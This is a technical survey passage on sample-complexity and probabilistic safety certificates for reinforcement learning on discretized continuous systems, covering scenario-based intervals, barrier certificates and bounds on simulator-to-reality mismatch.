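The δ in β + δ comes from a proof about an MDP, but a learner that observes only cells is not dealing with one. Starre and colleagues show this with an example that has four states and a single action. State 1 leads to state 3 with probability 0.6, and state 2 leads to state 3 with probability 0.4. Both otherwise lead to state 4. State 3 always leads to state 1, and state 4 always leads to state 2. States 1 and 2 share a cell, and the run starts in state 1.

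The first departure from the shared cell leads to state 3 with probability 0.6, and the second with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the two were independent, both would lead to state 3 with probability 0.312. The actual probability is 0.36, because a visit to state 3 sends the system back to state 1, from which it is again more likely to go to state 3.

The samples depend on each other, and they come from different distributions because the system leaves the cell sometimes from state 1 and sometimes from state 2. Either problem alone would be manageable. Proofs for ordinary MDPs can handle dependent samples, but they rely on every visit to a state having the same distribution of outcomes. Starre and colleagues prove that differing distributions are not a problem if the samples are independent.

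Their repair compares each observed next cell with the transition probabilities at the state where the system actually was. Given everything that happened earlier, the expected difference is zero, even though successive differences are not independent. A sequence with this property is a martingale difference sequence, and the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality limits its sum. After N visits to a cell and action, the total absolute error of the estimated probabilities exceeds x with probability at most

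2^S e^{−Nx²/8}

Independent samples would have Nx²/2 in the exponent, so the repair quadruples the number of visits needed. With 1,000 cells, x = 0.1 and a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the learner needs about 566,000 visits instead of 141,000.

The estimates are then close to an average over the states that the learner visited. The weights in this average change with the policy, so no fixed finite MDP generates the data. The guarantee still holds only because the limits η_R and η_T apply to every pair of states in a cell, whatever the weights.

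Starre and colleagues apply this to R-MAX, an algorithm that assigns the highest possible reward to any action it has not tried often enough, and so explores it. The number of steps is polynomial in the number of cells, and the performance loss has an extra term that grows with η_R and η_T. They assume that every policy keeps returning to every state, so the result excludes systems in which a crash is unrecoverable. It also covers only cells whose states have similar rewards and transitions. Grouping states by similar optimal action values is not enough, since David Abel and colleagues had earlier given a counterexample in which R-MAX loses its guarantee on such cells. The six-cell grid for the braking vehicle groups states this way, but the 18-cell grid from the one-step test meets the stricter condition.

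A simulator removes the problem. The engineer draws a state in the cell from a fixed distribution, simulates one step and records the next cell. These samples are independent, and the finite MDP has fixed weights. Other work either assumes independent samples, which a continuous run cannot provide, or proves convergence in the limit. The convergence theorem of Kara and colleagues, which is of the second kind, does not require independence, but it gives no number of steps and so cannot provide a δ.

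### How much experience the learner needs

Prashant and Easwaran list the published bounds for model-free algorithms. Take 1,000 cells, 4 actions and a value error of 0.1, and ignore constants and logarithms:

| Algorithm | Source of experience | Growth per cell and action | Steps at γ = 0.9 | Steps at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed Q-learning | one continuous run | 1/(α⁴(1 − γ)⁸) | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10²³ |
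| Q-learning with exploration bonuses | one continuous run | 1/(α²(1 − γ)⁷) | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Probabilistic Delayed Q-learning | short runs directed to chosen states | 1/(α³(1 − γ)³) | 4 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10¹² |
| Speedy Q-learning | simulator | 1/(α²(1 − γ)⁴) | 4 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10¹³ |
| Variance-reduced Q-learning | simulator | 1/(α²(1 − γ)³) | 4 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10¹¹ |

At a million steps per second, 4 × 10¹⁵ steps take 127 years and 4 × 10⁸ take under seven minutes. Including the logarithmic factors would widen the gap, since with δ = 0.01 they multiply the bound for Delayed Q-learning by about 370 and the one for variance-reduced Q-learning by 35.

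Much of the difference comes from the simulator, which can start from any state and so makes each sample independent of the last. Delayed Q-learning, as Strehl and colleagues designed it, learns from one continuous run without resets, so a rare state may not recur for a long time.

The last row goes back to Wainwright's *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal* (2019). An ordinary Q-learning update is noisy because the value of a random next state can vary over the whole possible range. Wainwright's algorithm first uses a large batch of samples to estimate the expected next values for a fixed reference table. Each later update only has to estimate how the current table's expected next values differ from the reference's, which is less noisy because the difference is small. The algorithm periodically replaces the reference with the current table. This method reduces the worst-case growth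 in the number of samples from the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ) to the third. According to *Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2023), each step of the basic simulator version of Q-learning uses one sample for every state and action, or 4,000 samples in this example.

The figures for Delayed Q-learning and variance-reduced Q-learning come with different guarantees. The original bound for Delayed Q-learning limits the number of steps at which the policy is more than α below optimal. Wainwright's bound limits the error in the value table, and a policy that follows a table with error e can lose up to 2e/(1 − γ). Guaranteeing a policy loss of at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9 therefore requires a table accurate to 0.005. This increases the number of samples 400-fold, from 4 × 10⁸ to 1.6 × 10¹¹, which would take about 44 hours to simulate.

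Better algorithms cannot reduce the number of samples much further. Wainwright's bound already matches the worst-case lower limit for finite MDPs up to a logarithmic factor. In *Variance-Reduced Cascade Q-learning*, Boveiri and Mohajerin Esfahani (2024) add a second way of reducing the variance and prove that the resulting algorithm is minimax optimal, meaning that no algorithm has a better worst-case rate. Using fewer cells would help much more. The uniform four-dimensional grid from the Lipschitz calculation has 8 × 10¹⁰ cells, and with four actions it would need 3.2 × 10¹⁶ samples to estimate the table to the same accuracy.

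### Bucket-QR-Max and its random partition

Trapasso and colleagues combine the two errors in a single theorem for Bucket-QR-Max (2025). The algorithm handles tasks whose reward depends on past events, such as collecting a letter before going to an office, and tracks those events with a small automaton. It learns the movement between cells once and reuses it for every automaton state. With 1,000 cells, 4 actions and 10 automaton states, it has to learn 14,000 components instead of 40,000.

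The weak point is the limit on the width of every cell, because Trapasso and colleagues do not determine how likely SimHash is to break it. They suggest that more random planes would reduce this probability. However, standard SimHash uses planes through the origin, so states that lie in the same direction from the origin, such as (1, 1) and (10, 10), share a cell however many planes there are. The engineer can avoid this by shifting the planes away from the origin.

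The engineer can also compute the cell widths before training starts and discard a partition whose cells are wider than the limit allows. Once the planes are fixed, each cell in a bounded state space is a region with flat sides, and two linear programs per coordinate give its exact width. The limit is harder to set, because it depends on the Lipschitz constant and on another constant that the theorem does not specify.

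The proof for the learning part treats the cells as the states of an MDP with independent samples, so it needs something like the martingale repair. The required number of visits also looks too low. For 1,000 cells, 4 actions, α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the theorem requires about 7 × 10⁷ visits to each cell-action pair. Including the factor of 2^S from the paper's inequality for transition probabilities raises this to about 9 × 10⁸.

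In their experiments, Trapasso and colleagues counted a transition as known after 39 visits. On continuous versions of two grid games, Bucket-QR-Max reached near-optimal performance in about 50 episodes, while a deep Q-network needed more than 500. However, the theorem gives no guarantee for these runs because they used a threshold of 39.

### Learning on a finite model that nobody builds

Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the probability that a system completes a task within T steps. The engineer does not know the dynamics and never computes the finite MDP. The learner receives the representative point of the current cell instead of the exact state. For any policy on the cells, the success probabilities in the real and finite problems differ by at most e, which has the same form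 as the earlier gridding margin for safety probabilities. A convergent learner therefore finds a policy whose success probability is within 2e of the best. The engineer can choose e in advance and calculate the cell size from it, but must know the Lipschitz constant. The theorem holds in the limit of infinite training and does not give the number of episodes needed.

It also relies on convergence results for finite MDPs, but a learner that observes only which cell the continuous state is in is not interacting with a finite MDP. Those results would apply directly if a simulator moved the system to the cell's representative point after every step.

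Lavaei and colleagues tested Q-learning with a million episodes on two small problems, each with the aim of staying safe for ten steps:

| Cell size | Room heating: learned estimate | Room heating: error bound e | Road traffic: learned estimate | Road traffic: error bound e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9698 | 0.2468 | 0.9856 | 0.0160 |
| 0.05 | 0.9543 | 1.2339 | 0.9993 | 0.0798 |
| 0.2 | 0.9732 | 4.9357 | 0.9999 | 0.3193 |

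The best achievable probabilities on the finite models are about 0.975 for the room and 0.9995 for the road. Three of the six combinations in the table show that the two errors need not shrink together. On the road, the finest grid has the tightest bound but the worst estimate, because a million episodes are not enough to learn so many cells. In the room, the bound exceeds 1 at cell sizes of 0.05 and 0.2, so it gives no guarantee, yet the estimates are within about 0.02 of the optimum. The learned figures are Q-table entries, not measured success rates, and on the road the coarsest grid's estimate is slightly higher than the true optimum.

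For a seven-dimensional model of a BMW 320i avoiding an obstacle, Lavaei and colleagues trained a neural network instead of using a grid, but they have no convergence guarantee for the network.

### A learner that may answer "unresolved"

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) offers a way to avoid the dependence on the policy, at least for finite MDPs. It requires the discounted safety cost of a run to stay within a budget with high probability.

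The algorithm draws the same number of next states for every state and action from a simulator. From these samples it builds, for each state and action, a set of transition distributions compatible with the data. It then adds the remaining safety budget to the state and works backwards from the last step, always assuming the worst distribution in the set. This gives an upper limit on the probability that a given policy exceeds its budget. The algorithm rounds the budget down and every cost up to keep this limit conservative.

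With high probability, all the sets contain the true distributions at the same time. The limits then hold for every policy in the class, including one the engineer picks after seeing the data. There is no factor M, because the samples cover every state and action equally. Among the policies that pass, the algorithm returns the one with the best estimated reward. If none passes, it returns "unresolved". A safe policy may still exist but be too close to the limit for the available data to confirm.

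Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of samples is

SA × [ 1/((1 − γ)³α²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

where ρ is a margin in the violation probability. The algorithm's reward is within α of the best policy that stays below the limit by at least ρ, apart from any error in the planning step. Lu and Yi prove a matching lower bound. For 1,000 states, 4 actions, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, a margin of 0.01 requires 8 × 10⁸ samples, half of them for the reward and half for safety. A margin of 0.001 requires 4 × 10¹⁰, almost all for safety.

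The method needs a known limit on how many states can follow any action, and a planner that can find the best policy among those that pass. Lu and Yi assume such a planner and do not show that it can run fast.

They also assume that the state space is finite. On a discretized system, the worst-case calculation would still be valid if each cell's set contained the transition probabilities of every state in the cell, and each cell were assigned the highest cost of any state in it. The engineer could widen each set by the certified difference between states in its cell. A sampled certificate does not cover the exceptional states in B, so the limit on the violation probability rises by the chance of meeting one of them, which is at most HMε. With a horizon of 100 steps and ε = 10⁻⁴, HMε is 1 per cent if M = 1, but it reaches 100 per cent at M = 100, which makes the limit useless.

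## What simulation experiments show about sampled certificates

An engineer can test a certificate in a simulator by running the finished policy on fresh scenarios and counting the violations. If the measured rate clearly exceeds ε, either the original scenarios were an unlucky draw, which has probability at most β, or there is a mistake in the proof or code. If the rate is far below ε, the bound is loose. Ten thousand runs are enough to measure a rate of 25 per cent to within about one percentage point.

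Testing β takes much more work, because the engineer has to repeat the whole procedure with new scenarios each time. If ten certificates all hold, the engineer can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above 26 per cent. These tests cannot reveal an error in the simulator, because it supplies both the scenarios and the test runs.

In the experiments below, the random case is a whole run, and ε limits the probability that the run fails its task.

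### Turning noise samples into probability intervals

*Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (Badings, Abate and colleagues, 2021) addresses planning for systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and control input, plus a random disturbance. The engineer knows the linear part exactly but has only samples of the disturbance. The task is to reach a goal region within a fixed number of steps without entering a forbidden region.

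The method divides the state space into cells and gives each action a target point, usually the centre of a cell. The controller computes the input that would bring the system to the target if there were no disturbance. An action is available in a cell only if a permitted input of this kind exists for every state in the cell. The next state is the target plus the disturbance, wherever in the cell the system started, so each available action has the same transition probabilities from every state in the cell.

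This removes the discretization error that the earlier certificates had to bound. Coarse cells instead leave fewer actions to choose from, because fewer targets can be reached from every state in a large cell. The method also needs as many independent controls as state coordinates. A drone with three controls and six coordinates meets this condition if the engineer treats two time steps as one.

Only the transition probabilities remain unknown. To estimate them for one action, the engineer adds each of the N sampled disturbances to the target point and counts how many of the resulting points land in each cell. The scenario approach turns this count into an interval for the probability. The engineer discards some samples, starting with the outermost, and scales the cell by a factor λ until it just covers the rest. This is a scenario problem with one decision variable. If the engineer discards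 every sample outside the real cell, the scaled cell fits inside the real one, and if the engineer discards one fewer, it extends beyond it. The scenario theorem bounds the probability of landing in each scaled cell, and the probability for the real cell lies between the probabilities for these two scaled cells.

If n of the N samples land in the cell, the limits of the interval are

- lower limit: the p at which n or more hits in N trials have probability β/(2N)
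- upper limit: the p at which n or fewer hits have probability β/(2N)

The 2 appears because the interval has two limits, and the N appears because the number of discarded samples depends on the data. With β = 0.01, the interval runs from 0.11 to 0.44 for 25 hits in 100 samples, and from 0.23 to 0.27 for 3,200 hits in 12,800 samples.

The policy must then work for the worst probabilities in these intervals. Suppose an action can lead to three cells, from which the system succeeds with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0. The intervals for reaching them are 0.5 to 0.8, 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.05 to 0.2. The lower limits add up to 0.65, and in the worst case the remaining 0.35 goes to the cells with the lowest success probabilities first. The third cell gets 0.2, the second 0.3 and the first 0.5, so the action's worst-case success probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6. The planner does this calculation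 for every cell and action, working backwards from the last step, and picks the action with the highest worst-case probability in each cell. If all the intervals are correct, the result is a lower limit on the real success probability.

The theorem does not cover one step of the method. If no sample lands in a cell, Badings and colleagues set the probability of reaching it to zero, whereas the theorem's upper limit for such a cell is about 0.4 per cent at N = 3,200 and β = 0.01. A collision with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening at each step has a 73 per cent chance of not appearing in 3,200 samples, and the planner then treats it as impossible. This matters little if the target is a success probability of 75 per cent, but it could invalidate a certificate for a system that is allowed to fail only once in a million runs.

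### Certified and measured failure rates

In the main experiment of Badings and colleagues, a simulated drone has 64 steps to fly through turbulence to a goal region while avoiding obstacles. The grid has 25,515 cells. They started with 25 disturbance samples and doubled the number repeatedly. From 3,200 samples onwards, the guaranteed success probability was at least 0.75. They measured the actual success rate in 10,000 simulated flights for each sample size and repeated the experiment ten times. The drone consistently did better than the guarantee.

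Planning on the same grid with the observed frequencies in place of the intervals produced policies that succeeded much less often than the model predicted. A planner selects the actions with the highest estimated success, so among thousands of estimates it tends to pick those that are too high by chance.

On a computer with 32 cores, finding the available actions took 15 minutes, and all the rounds up to 3,200 samples took another 22 minutes. Much of this time goes into the worst-case calculation. Mathiesen speeds up this calculation by splitting it into a sorting phase and a summing phase, and running both in parallel.

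However, the drone's certificate has no overall confidence level. The value β = 0.01 applies to each interval separately, and a model with 25,515 cells has so many intervals that their failure probabilities add up to far more than 1. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023), a longer version of the work, corrects this by dividing an overall β among the different intervals. For the drone, an overall β of 0.05 would require about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ per interval, and keeping the intervals as narrow as before would take just under three times as many samples.

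The longer version applies the correction to a satellite that must dock with another while avoiding a third. The grid has 158,125 cells, and an overall β of 0.05 leaves 7.9 × 10⁻⁹ for each interval. With 3,200 samples and deliberately strong simulated noise, the certified failure probability was 0.44 and the measured one 0.26. The full model had 339 million transitions. Finding the available actions took half an hour, and computing the intervals, writing the model and finding the policy took another 41 minutes. With 20,000 samples, the model no longer fitted into 64 gigabytes of memory. Merging cells with similar success probabilities at each time step made this case solvable too.

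A smaller docking problem, with four state coordinates and 3,200 cells, shows where the looseness comes from. Badings and colleagues ran it with normal noise and with ten times the noise variance, drawing new samples for the stronger noise:

| Samples N | Certified ε, normal noise | Measured | Certified ε, strong noise | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
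| 400 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 1,600 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The measured rate hardly changes with N, while the certified rate falls towards it as N grows. Nearly all the looseness in the bound therefore comes from uncertainty about the noise, which more samples reduce, and none comes from differences between states in the same cell. Each of the eight computations took less than half a minute. The table also shows no violation of the bound, although β was again 0.01 per interval.

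For comparison, the experiments included an existing method that plans directly with sampled disturbances and gives no confidence level. It predicted failure rates of 0.12 under normal noise and 0.60 under strong noise, but the measured rates were 0.17 and 0.81. It also fixes all control inputs in advance, so it cannot correct for a disturbance during the run.

A main motivation of both papers is to avoid assuming Gaussian noise, but neither tests what happens when an engineer makes this assumption wrongly. The closest experiment, on heating a single room, compares the sampled method with StocHy, a tool that needs the exact noise distribution and was given the correct one, a Gaussian. Without knowing the distribution, the sampled method gave similar guarantees in this two-dimensional problem, slightly better near the goal temperature and slightly worse near the edge of the grid. StocHy took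 45 minutes to build its model, compared with about seven seconds for the sampled method with 12,800 samples.

### A barrier certificate for a finished policy

Singh and Easwaran (2024), in *PAS*, certify policies that someone has already trained, without dividing the states into cells. They start from the barrier certificate, a function B that separates a safe region of states from the rest. It has to meet two conditions:

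- B(s) ≥ 0 at every initial state s.
- If B(s) ≥ 0, then B(s′) ≥ 0 at every possible next state s′.

A run that starts in the region where B ≥ 0 can then never leave it. If the region contains no unsafe states, the system is safe.

Proving the second condition requires a model of the environment, which is usually unavailable in reinforcement learning. Singh and Easwaran therefore solve an optimisation problem with a chance constraint instead. They choose w and b in the linear function B(s) = w·s + b to maximise the lowest value of B among the next states. The chance constraint requires the discounted cost of unsafe behaviour in a run to stay below a threshold with probability at least 1 − ε. The simulator reports this cost at every step, so the algorithm doesn't need a list of unsafe states.

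To solve the problem, they simulate N runs, discard the k runs whose cost exceeds the threshold, and fit B to the rest. The certified violation probability is

ε = (1/N) [ k + ln(1/β) + √( ln²(1/β) + 2k ln(1/β) ) ]

The experiments tested the method on three tasks. In the first, an agent must reach a goal by going around a forbidden ellipse. The second is the mountain car with a forbidden zone at one end of its track. In the third, a cart must balance a pole without moving too far to either side. For each task, one policy was trained fully and another was stopped early, and these are called the "safe" and "unsafe" policies. The table below gives the results for N = 10,000 and β = 10⁻⁵. Its last column comes from solving the formula for k.

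| Task | Policy | Certified ε | Share of sampled runs over the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | safe | 0.003 | under 0.1% |
| Navigation | unsafe | 0.667 | about 63% |
| Mountain car | safe | 0.176 | about 16% |
| Mountain car | unsafe | 0.697 | about 66% |
| Cart and pole | safe | 0.016 | about 1% |
| Cart and pole | unsafe | 0.859 | about 81% |

The bounds are fairly tight, and ranking the two policies in each task by their bounds gives the correct order. But a run could enter the unsafe area without counting as a violation, because the threshold was 20 and each unsafe step added 10 to the total in the first two tasks and 5 in the third, before discounting. A navigation run, for example, could spend two steps inside the ellipse and still count as safe.

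The formula for ε does not include the fitted function B, and the policy is fixed before the runs, so the certificate amounts to counting failures in a random sample. For the safe cart policy, a standard binomial limit on the same count gives 1.5 per cent, compared with the reported 1.6. The reported figure is sound for runs from the usual starting states. It does not cover runs that start elsewhere in the fitted region, although Singh and Easwaran state their goal in terms of runs within that region.

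The fitted regions also contain unsafe states. For the mountain car, the safe policy's region included 9,433 sampled states from the forbidden zone, not many fewer than the 11,218 for the unsafe policy. In navigation, some overlap is hard to avoid because a linear function's single flat boundary cannot exclude an ellipse from the middle of a region. Singh and Easwaran drew another 10,000 navigation runs to plot inside the fitted regions but report neither a violation rate for these runs nor the computing time.

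### Training on states between two barriers

Prashant and Easwaran (2026) extend this method and use the certificates to improve the policy. They fit two barriers to the same runs. The conservative barrier starts with a region around the initial states and grows, while the generous one starts with nearly all states and shrinks. States inside the generous region but outside the conservative one are "tentatively unsafe", and the policy needs more training there.

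To find states between the two barriers, the algorithm uses a trained variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The first compresses an image of the state into a short list of numbers, and the second turns such a list back into an image. Both barriers are linear functions of these numbers, so the algorithm can pick points between the barriers and decode them into new states that resemble the ones it has seen.

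The second phase of training concentrates on these states. If the simulator can start in any state, an expert can set up runs that begin in them. Otherwise, the algorithm searches the recorded runs for those that passed close to these states and continues training the policy from the initial states of those runs.

The experiments used a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, and the cart with a pole. Prashant and Easwaran first trained each policy for 100,000 episodes with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and then for another 100,000 with their own method or an alternative. Each certificate used 1,000 runs and β = 0.001. The table gives the reported lower and upper limits on the violation probability:

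| Second phase | Ant | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| More PPO | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.43 |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| States between the barriers | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.15 |

Curriculum adversarial training, the strongest alternative by this measure, exposes the policy to deliberately harmful disturbances. The new method lowered the upper limit further in both tasks. The average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, also rose from 0.62 to 0.94 for the ant and from 0.80 to 0.96 for the cart. An upper limit of 0.15 still allows roughly one run in seven to break the safety rule.

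The gap between the two limits is harder to interpret. The first-phase gaps are 0.30 and 0.27, while an ordinary confidence interval from 1,000 runs would be about 0.09 wide if a quarter of the runs failed. So counting failures would have narrowed the limits considerably without any retraining.

Both limits also come from the same formula. With m parameters in the barrier and k violations, it is

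ε ≥ (1/N) [ k + m − 1 + √( 2(k + m − 1) ln(1/β) ) ]

This is meant to be the smallest ε that the scenario theorem can certify as an upper bound on the violation probability. Prashant and Easwaran also read the inequality as a lower bound, which the theorem does not support. A valid lower bound would need a separate argument, such as an upper bound on the share of safe runs.

Even as an upper limit, the formula is too low when violations are rare. For m = 2 and no violations in 1,000 runs, it gives ε = 0.0047. But a policy that fails in 0.5 per cent of runs has a 0.7 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, which is seven times the stated β. At the violation rates in the table, this error makes little difference. Prashant and Easwaran compare their limits with a measured violation rate only for the cart, in a plot.

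### Whether a certificate survives retraining

Each certificate in the last two studies describes runs of one policy. Retraining changes the policy's actions, which changes the states it visits and its probability of failure, so Prashant and Easwaran compute new limits after the second phase. The new runs must start from the original distribution of initial states, because the second phase trains on a different selection. An engineer who keeps retraining until a certificate looks good enough must also divide β among all the attempts.

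An old certificate can sometimes still bound the new policy's failure probability. If both policies are deterministic and run from the same state with the same random numbers, the two runs are identical until they reach a state where the policies choose different actions. The new policy's failure probability is therefore at most the old ε plus the probability that a run of the old policy reaches such a state.

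The engineer can estimate this second probability from fresh runs of the old policy, without running the new one. If the policies disagree somewhere in 30 of 1,000 runs, the probability of a disagreement is at most about 5 per cent with confidence 0.999. An old ε of 0.01 then becomes about 0.06. This method could be useful if testing the new policy is dangerous. But it can only raise ε, so it cannot show that retraining made the policy safer. It also fails for the ant, whose actions are continuous, because two trained policies will differ at least slightly in almost every state.

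A certificate for the model, in contrast, can stay valid when the policy changes. The intervals of Badings and colleagues describe the disturbance, so if they are correct, they hold for every policy on the grid. The engineer can then reuse them to plan again and get a valid guarantee for the new policy. A discretization certificate based on the optimal action values also stays valid, because those values do not depend on the learned policy. But the engineer has to bound the factor M again, since it depends on which states the policy visits.

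### Few dimensions and no plain grid for comparison

The experiments that divide the state space into cells have two to six state coordinates. The satellite problem uses 158,125 cells, but four of its coordinates are divided into only five intervals each. Adding a seventh coordinate with five intervals would multiply the number of cells by five and the number of transitions by up to 125. The ant has many more coordinates, but its certificate uses no cells. According to Mathiesen, existing verification methods for random systems either scale poorly with dimension or give loose bounds.

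Every experiment used a simulator as the ground truth. The test runs had the same dynamics and noise as the runs used to compute the certificate, which is the most favourable case for a sampled guarantee.

None of these studies compares a grid chosen by chance-constrained optimisation with a plain grid of the same size, and the abstract of *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State-Spaces Through Discretization* mentions no such test. The comparison between intervals and observed frequencies comes closest, but it used the same cells for both. A direct test would train the same learner on both grids with the same amount of experience, then measure how much value each policy loses and how often two states in a cell differ by more than the allowance.

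For the braking vehicle, the two grids can be compared by hand. The certified grid had six cells with boundaries at 10, 25, 35, 55 and 85 metres. A plain grid with six equal cells has boundaries about every 16.7 metres. With the same allowance of 1.5, the plain grid breaks the constraint in 20 per cent of cases, compared with at most 1 per cent for the certified grid. If training visits all positions equally often, the learner on the plain grid brakes anywhere below 50 metres. A vehicle that starts beyond 50 metres therefore always stops in time, but it brakes one or two steps early and loses between 1 and 1.9 in reward. On the certified grid, it loses no reward. An experiment that counted only collisions would show no difference between the two grids.

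## What remains of the certificate when the environment model is wrong

The confidence 1 − β accounts for the chance of drawing unrepresentative scenarios, but not for differences between the simulator and the real machine. If the simulator models only dry roads, drawing more scenarios from it doesn't show how the policy performs on wet ones. To certify anything about the real machine, the engineer needs a bound on how much its behaviour can differ from the simulator's.

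### Five kinds of model mismatch

The simulator may model the noise incorrectly, for instance by using Gaussian gusts when real gusts are occasionally much stronger. It may also have a wrong parameter. If the vehicle's brakes decelerate it at 7.8 metres per second squared instead of 8, it needs 25.6 metres to stop. With the boundary at 35 metres, it starts braking somewhere between 25 and 35 metres from the wall, so about 6 per cent of runs end in a collision.

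The simulator may omit a state variable. Hot brakes are weaker than cold ones, but a simulator that records only the position predicts the same braking for both. A simulator that was once accurate may also become inaccurate as the machine changes, for example when its brake pads wear. Some events, such as a patch of oil on the road, are so rare or unfamiliar that nobody has simulated them.

Prashant and Easwaran exclude all five by assuming that their training runs represent deployment. A wrong parameter breaks this assumption on every run, but an oil patch breaks it on very few.

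### Adding the total variation distance to ε

The total variation distance between two distributions P and P′, here without the factor of two in the constant L_TV, is

d(P, P′) = max_A |P(A) − P′(A)|

where the maximum is over all events A. Let P be the simulator's distribution of runs and P′ the real one. "The run breaks the constraint" is one such event, so if its probability is at most ε under P, it is at most ε + d(P, P′) under P′. For example, if the road is wet on 2 per cent of runs and the simulator is exact on all others, the distance is at most 0.02, and a certificate of ε = 0.01 becomes 0.03. This is an average over all runs, and the vehicle may still crash every time the road is wet.

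A small error at each step can add up over a run. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened before, the simulated and real distributions of the next state are within distance d of each other. One can then run both systems side by side, with their random numbers arranged so that they make the same move with probability at least 1 − d. Two runs of H steps differ only if they separate at some step, so the distance between the distributions of whole runs is at most

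1 − (1 − d)^H ≤ Hd

With d = 0.001 and 200 steps, Hd is 0.2 and the exact expression gives 0.18, so the certificate rises from 0.01 to about 0.2. Few simulators are accurate enough to reach d = 0.001. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, either a constant bias of 0.0025σ or an error of 0.2 per cent in σ is enough to produce a distance of 0.001.

A certificate for the cells needs a further correction, because the discretization error depends on the dynamics as well as on the sampled states. The six-cell grid for the braking vehicle satisfied its constraint with ε = 0.01 on a dry road. A wet road that halves the braking power changes the optimal action values, and the same grid violates the constraint in about 16 per cent of cases. The sampled positions are uniform on both roads, so the total variation distance between the two sets of scenarios is zero. If the optimal action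 values differ by at most e between the simulator and the machine, the difference in these values between two states changes by at most 2e. The engineer can keep ε but must raise the allowance from b to b + 2e.

### The simulation lemma

A result known as the simulation lemma provides a value for e. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the simulator's expected rewards are wrong by at most e_r, and its transition distributions are within total variation distance e_p of the real ones. For a fixed policy, let V be its value in the simulator, V′ its value on the machine, and e the largest gap between them at any state. Write E and E′ for averages over the simulated and the real next state. At each state,

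|V′ − V| ≤ e_r + γ |E′[V′] − E′[V]| + γ |E′[V] − E[V]|

The middle term is at most γe. In the last term the same function V is averaged over two distributions, and since V varies by at most 1/(1 − γ), the term is at most γe_p/(1 − γ). Therefore e ≤ e_r + γe_p/(1 − γ) + γe, which gives

e ≤ e_r/(1 − γ) + γe_p/(1 − γ)²

The same bound holds for the difference between the optimal values. With γ = 0.99, e_r = 0 and e_p = 0.001, the bound is 9.9 out of a possible 100.

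The bound is nearly tight. In the simulator, a machine that earns 1 at every step and never breaks down has a value of 100. If the real machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of a breakdown that ends all rewards, its value is 91.

A policy that the simulator rates as nearly optimal can suffer this error twice, because its own value may be lower on the machine and the best achievable value may be higher. Together with the bound on discretization and learning errors from the earlier section, its total loss is at most

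2b/(1 − γ) + α_l + 2e_r/(1 − γ) + 2γe_p/(1 − γ)²

Better cells and longer training reduce only the first two terms.

### Measuring mismatch by distance moved

Total variation ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If a machine without noise lands a millimetre from the simulated point, e_p is 1 and the lemma gives no information. The same happens when an engineer builds the noise model from a list of N measured gusts. The model puts all its probability on at most N points, so its total variation distance from any smooth distribution is 1 however large N is, although its Wasserstein distance from the true gust distribution does shrink as N grows.

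For this reason, Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, use the Wasserstein distance to study what happens when a policy computed for an approximate model runs on the true system. Let w be the largest Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real transition distributions at any state and action. In the notation used here, their bound on the difference between the optimal values is

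|V*_real − V*_sim| ≤ (e_r + γL_V w)/(1 − γ)

where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of the optimal value function. The proof treats the two models alike, so the engineer can use the simulator's L_V and does not need to know how steep the real value function is.

The policy's loss is at most the change in its own value plus the change in the optimal value. The same argument bounds both changes, so the loss is at most 2(e_r + γL_V w)/(1 − γ). With the earlier values γ = 0.9 and L_V = 5.26, if a simulator has correct rewards but misplaces the next state by 1 per cent of its range, the loss is at most 0.95 out of 10. For the average cost per step over an unlimited run, the bound no longer involves dividing by 1 − γ, and the optimal averages differ by at most e_r plus a constant times w.

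Zhou and colleagues also bound the expected loss when the engineer learns a finite model from N observed transitions, drawn either from one continuous run or independently. With more cells, the model can describe the system more accurately but has less data for each cell.

The bound requires a smooth value function and small errors at every state, and the braking example meets neither condition. With brakes of 7.8 instead of 8, the reward for braking at 25.3 metres falls from 0 to −6. With e_r = 6, the bound on the loss is 120, although values in this example span only 15.2. The true average loss is below 0.3, because only about one run in sixteen encounters the critical stretch.

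### Chance constraints that hold for a whole ball of distributions

The engineer can also account for the mismatch in the constraint by requiring that violations have probability at most ε under every distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of the simulator's distribution P, not only under P itself. These distributions form a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around P.

A safety margin turns this into an ordinary chance constraint. Choose a margin m and match each real case with a simulated one so that the average distance between them is at most ρ. If the real case breaks the constraint, then either the simulated case lies within m of a violation or the two are more than m apart. An average distance of ρ allows the second possibility with probability at most ρ/m. For every distribution in the ball,

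P′[violation] ≤ P[case within m of a violation] + ρ/m

The engineer can certify the first term on the right with ordinary scenarios by tightening the constraint by m.

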